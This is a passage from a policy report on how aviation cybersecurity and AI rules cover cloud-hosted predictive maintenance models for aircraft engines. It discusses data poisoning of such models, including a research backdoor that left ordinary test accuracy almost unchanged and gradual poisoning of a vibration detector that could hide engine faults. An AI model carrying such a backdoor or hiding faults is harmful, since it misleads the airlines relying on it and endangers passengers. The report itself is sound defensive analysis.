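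The rules may apply differently when a manufacturer runs the platform. Airbus has to comply with Part-IS as a designer and producer of aircraft, but whether its duties extend to its Skywise subsidiary depends on the boundaries of its approved organisations. Cloud companies are also subject to NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. EASA's *To which organisations does Part-IS apply?* explains that Part-IS doesn't replace NIS 2, so an airline may have to comply with both. NIS 2 could require a cloud company to protect its servers, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of engine predictions.

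### Security standards for the aircraft

The main airworthiness security standard is called DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe. It sets out how a manufacturer should identify ways that unauthorised electronic access could endanger an aircraft, and show that it has dealt with them. DO-356A/ED-203A gives methods for doing this, and DO-355A/ED-204A covers security after delivery, including some ground systems that airlines use to support the aircraft.

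These standards would do little to stop the attack in the example because the intruder changes the data after it has left the aircraft. They are more relevant if someone uses a maintenance connection to send malicious software to the aircraft, or compromises the onboard computer that collects the readings. Even then, the manufacturer's main concern is safety in flight, so it may protect a computer that only records data less than one that controls an engine.

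EASA added a cybersecurity requirement to its certification standards for large aeroplanes in 2020. The FAA proposed a similar rule in August 2024 for transport aircraft, engines and propellers. The proposal would require manufacturers to assess the risks, reduce them, and tell operators how to maintain the protections. The FAA currently sets such requirements through "special conditions" for individual aircraft designs.

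As of June 1, 2026, the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). In its July audit, GAO still referred to the FAA's "current and proposed" certification processes. GAO criticised other parts of the FAA's cybersecurity work but found that these processes follow all of its key practices for reducing risks to avionics and air traffic systems. Neither that finding nor the proposed rule covers an airline's maintenance platform.

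The FAA can act without the new rule when it finds an unsafe condition on an aircraft. In February 2026, it required locking features on the network connections of certain Bombardier aircraft, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). If falsified data had hidden a dangerous engine fault, the FAA could use the same power to order inspections of the affected engines, but not changes to a cloud database.

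### Rules for artificial intelligence

On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07 on trustworthy AI. It is still a proposal, which EASA describes as detailed specifications that could eventually support AI across aviation. A second proposal is supposed to connect the general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned it for 2026, but a list of recent work that EASA gave to Asia-Pacific regulators in September did not include it.

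EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations would have to trace their data, check its quality, and keep training data separate from test data. Tracing the data would produce the provenance records described earlier, and quality checks would catch some false labels.

The proposal would also prohibit safety-related AI systems from learning continuously while in use. Engineers would have to train a new version separately and introduce it through a documented process. A false reading could then no longer change the model immediately, but it could still enter the training data for the next version. An attacker could therefore gradually poison the vibration detector described earlier, although the documented process would give engineers a chance to notice the drift.

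In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third version of its AI guidance for comment, extending it to more techniques and higher levels of automation. In the 2024 version, EASA already asked applicants to identify and address security threats specific to machine learning. That request is broad enough to include poisoning and adversarial perturbations, but the guidance isn't binding.

Engineers also need agreed methods for meeting such requirements. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and EUROCAE then hoped to publish the standard by the end of that year. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of December 31, 2026. EUROCAE has the same target for a separate draft report on information security in aviation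 AI. Until these documents are published, manufacturers have no finished standard from this group for judging how well a model resists false data.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. iTeh's *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard with criteria for judging whether such measures are adequate. But the Act's requirements don't apply directly to aircraft products. Article 108 instead requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI used as a safety component. EASA's proposal is part of that process.

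An advisory model on a cloud platform may not count as a safety component, and aircraft maintenance isn't on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. The Act's requirements on poisoning might therefore never apply to the model in the example, even after EASA finishes its rules.

### Who is left out?

| Rule or standard | Aircraft | Airline or maintenance company | Cloud supplier | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
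| FAA circular, for approved credit | Yes | Yes | Through the airline or manufacturer | As part of the approved system |
| Part-IS | Through its manufacturer | Yes | Through contracts, unless it has an aviation approval | Only as part of the organisation's risks |
| DO-326A/ED-202A and companions | Yes | Partly, after delivery | No | Mainly if it runs on the aircraft |
| FAA's 2024 proposal | Yes | Through the manufacturer's instructions | No | Only if it runs on a covered product |
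| EASA's AI proposal | Planned | Depends on the second proposal | Depends on the second proposal | Yes |
| ARP6983/ED-324, draft | Yes | Not its main subject | If it develops equipment to the standard | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Through aviation rules | Through aviation rules | Through aviation rules, if the tool is a safety component | Through aviation rules, if it is a safety component |

The largest gap in the rules concerns advisory models that a third party runs on the ground. In the United States, the airline doesn't need the FAA's approval for such a model, and the aircraft security rules don't cover the platform it runs on. In Europe, Part-IS requires the airline to consider the platform, but the airline may know little about how the supplier trains the model or protects its data. It could ask for this information in the contract, though a small airline may have little bargaining power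 with an engine manufacturer.

EASA might narrow this gap. Its rulemaking plan for AI lists maintenance organisations among those affected and Part-IS among the related regulations. In November 2025, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* showed AI-based tools as a separate strand of work. Its maintenance examples were support for visual inspection and troubleshooting, not predictions of remaining life.

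In its paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposed that a tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output for a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should undergo qualification, with stricter requirements where the risk is greater.

For predictive maintenance, the result of this test depends on what the model predicts. A mechanic normally inspects a part that the model flags as failing, which verifies the alert, but usually nobody inspects a part that it classifies as healthy. The false prediction of 80 cycles would therefore go unverified unless a scheduled inspection fell within the engine's last 15 cycles. An engineer's review of the prediction wouldn't be an independent check if it relied on the platform's own charts, because those charts would contain the same false readings.

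### Should advisory models need approval?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems used in maintenance should meet the same certification standards as any other aviation system. One reason to apply this to advisory models is that people may come to rely on them without formally deciding to. An airline might keep every required inspection but stop ordering the extra checks its engineers used to request. The airline would not have to apply for credit, so the regulator might not notice the change.

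The poisoning experiments provide another argument for requiring tests for deliberate manipulation. The backdoor that Mitra and colleagues planted barely changed the model's ordinary test results, so a supplier could show an airline excellent accuracy figures for a backdoored model. Unless a rule required manipulation tests, both companies might skip them.

There is also a good case for not requiring approval for advisory models. As long as an airline keeps all its inspections, an attacker who hides the model's warnings mostly removes the benefit the model added. Requiring approval could delay a useful tool or make it too expensive for smaller airlines, which would then miss faults it could have found. Nobody has publicly reported an attack on a maintenance model in service, and most of the experiments used simulated engines.

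A detailed testing rule would be hard to write on the present evidence. Regulators would have to choose how large a change in sensor data a model must withstand, and a model that passed at 1% of a sensor's range might fail at 2%. An intruder on a cloud platform could exceed either limit. Comparing the data with the original recordings would reveal changes of any size, and Part-IS already gives regulators a basis for asking European airlines whether they do this.

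The disagreement is mostly about whether advisory predictions remain advisory in practice. An airline can test this by supposing that the model reports every engine as healthy, then listing the inspection that would still find each serious fault in time. If no inspection would find a particular fault in time, the airline is relying on the model, and there is a strong case for treating the model like a system with approved credit.
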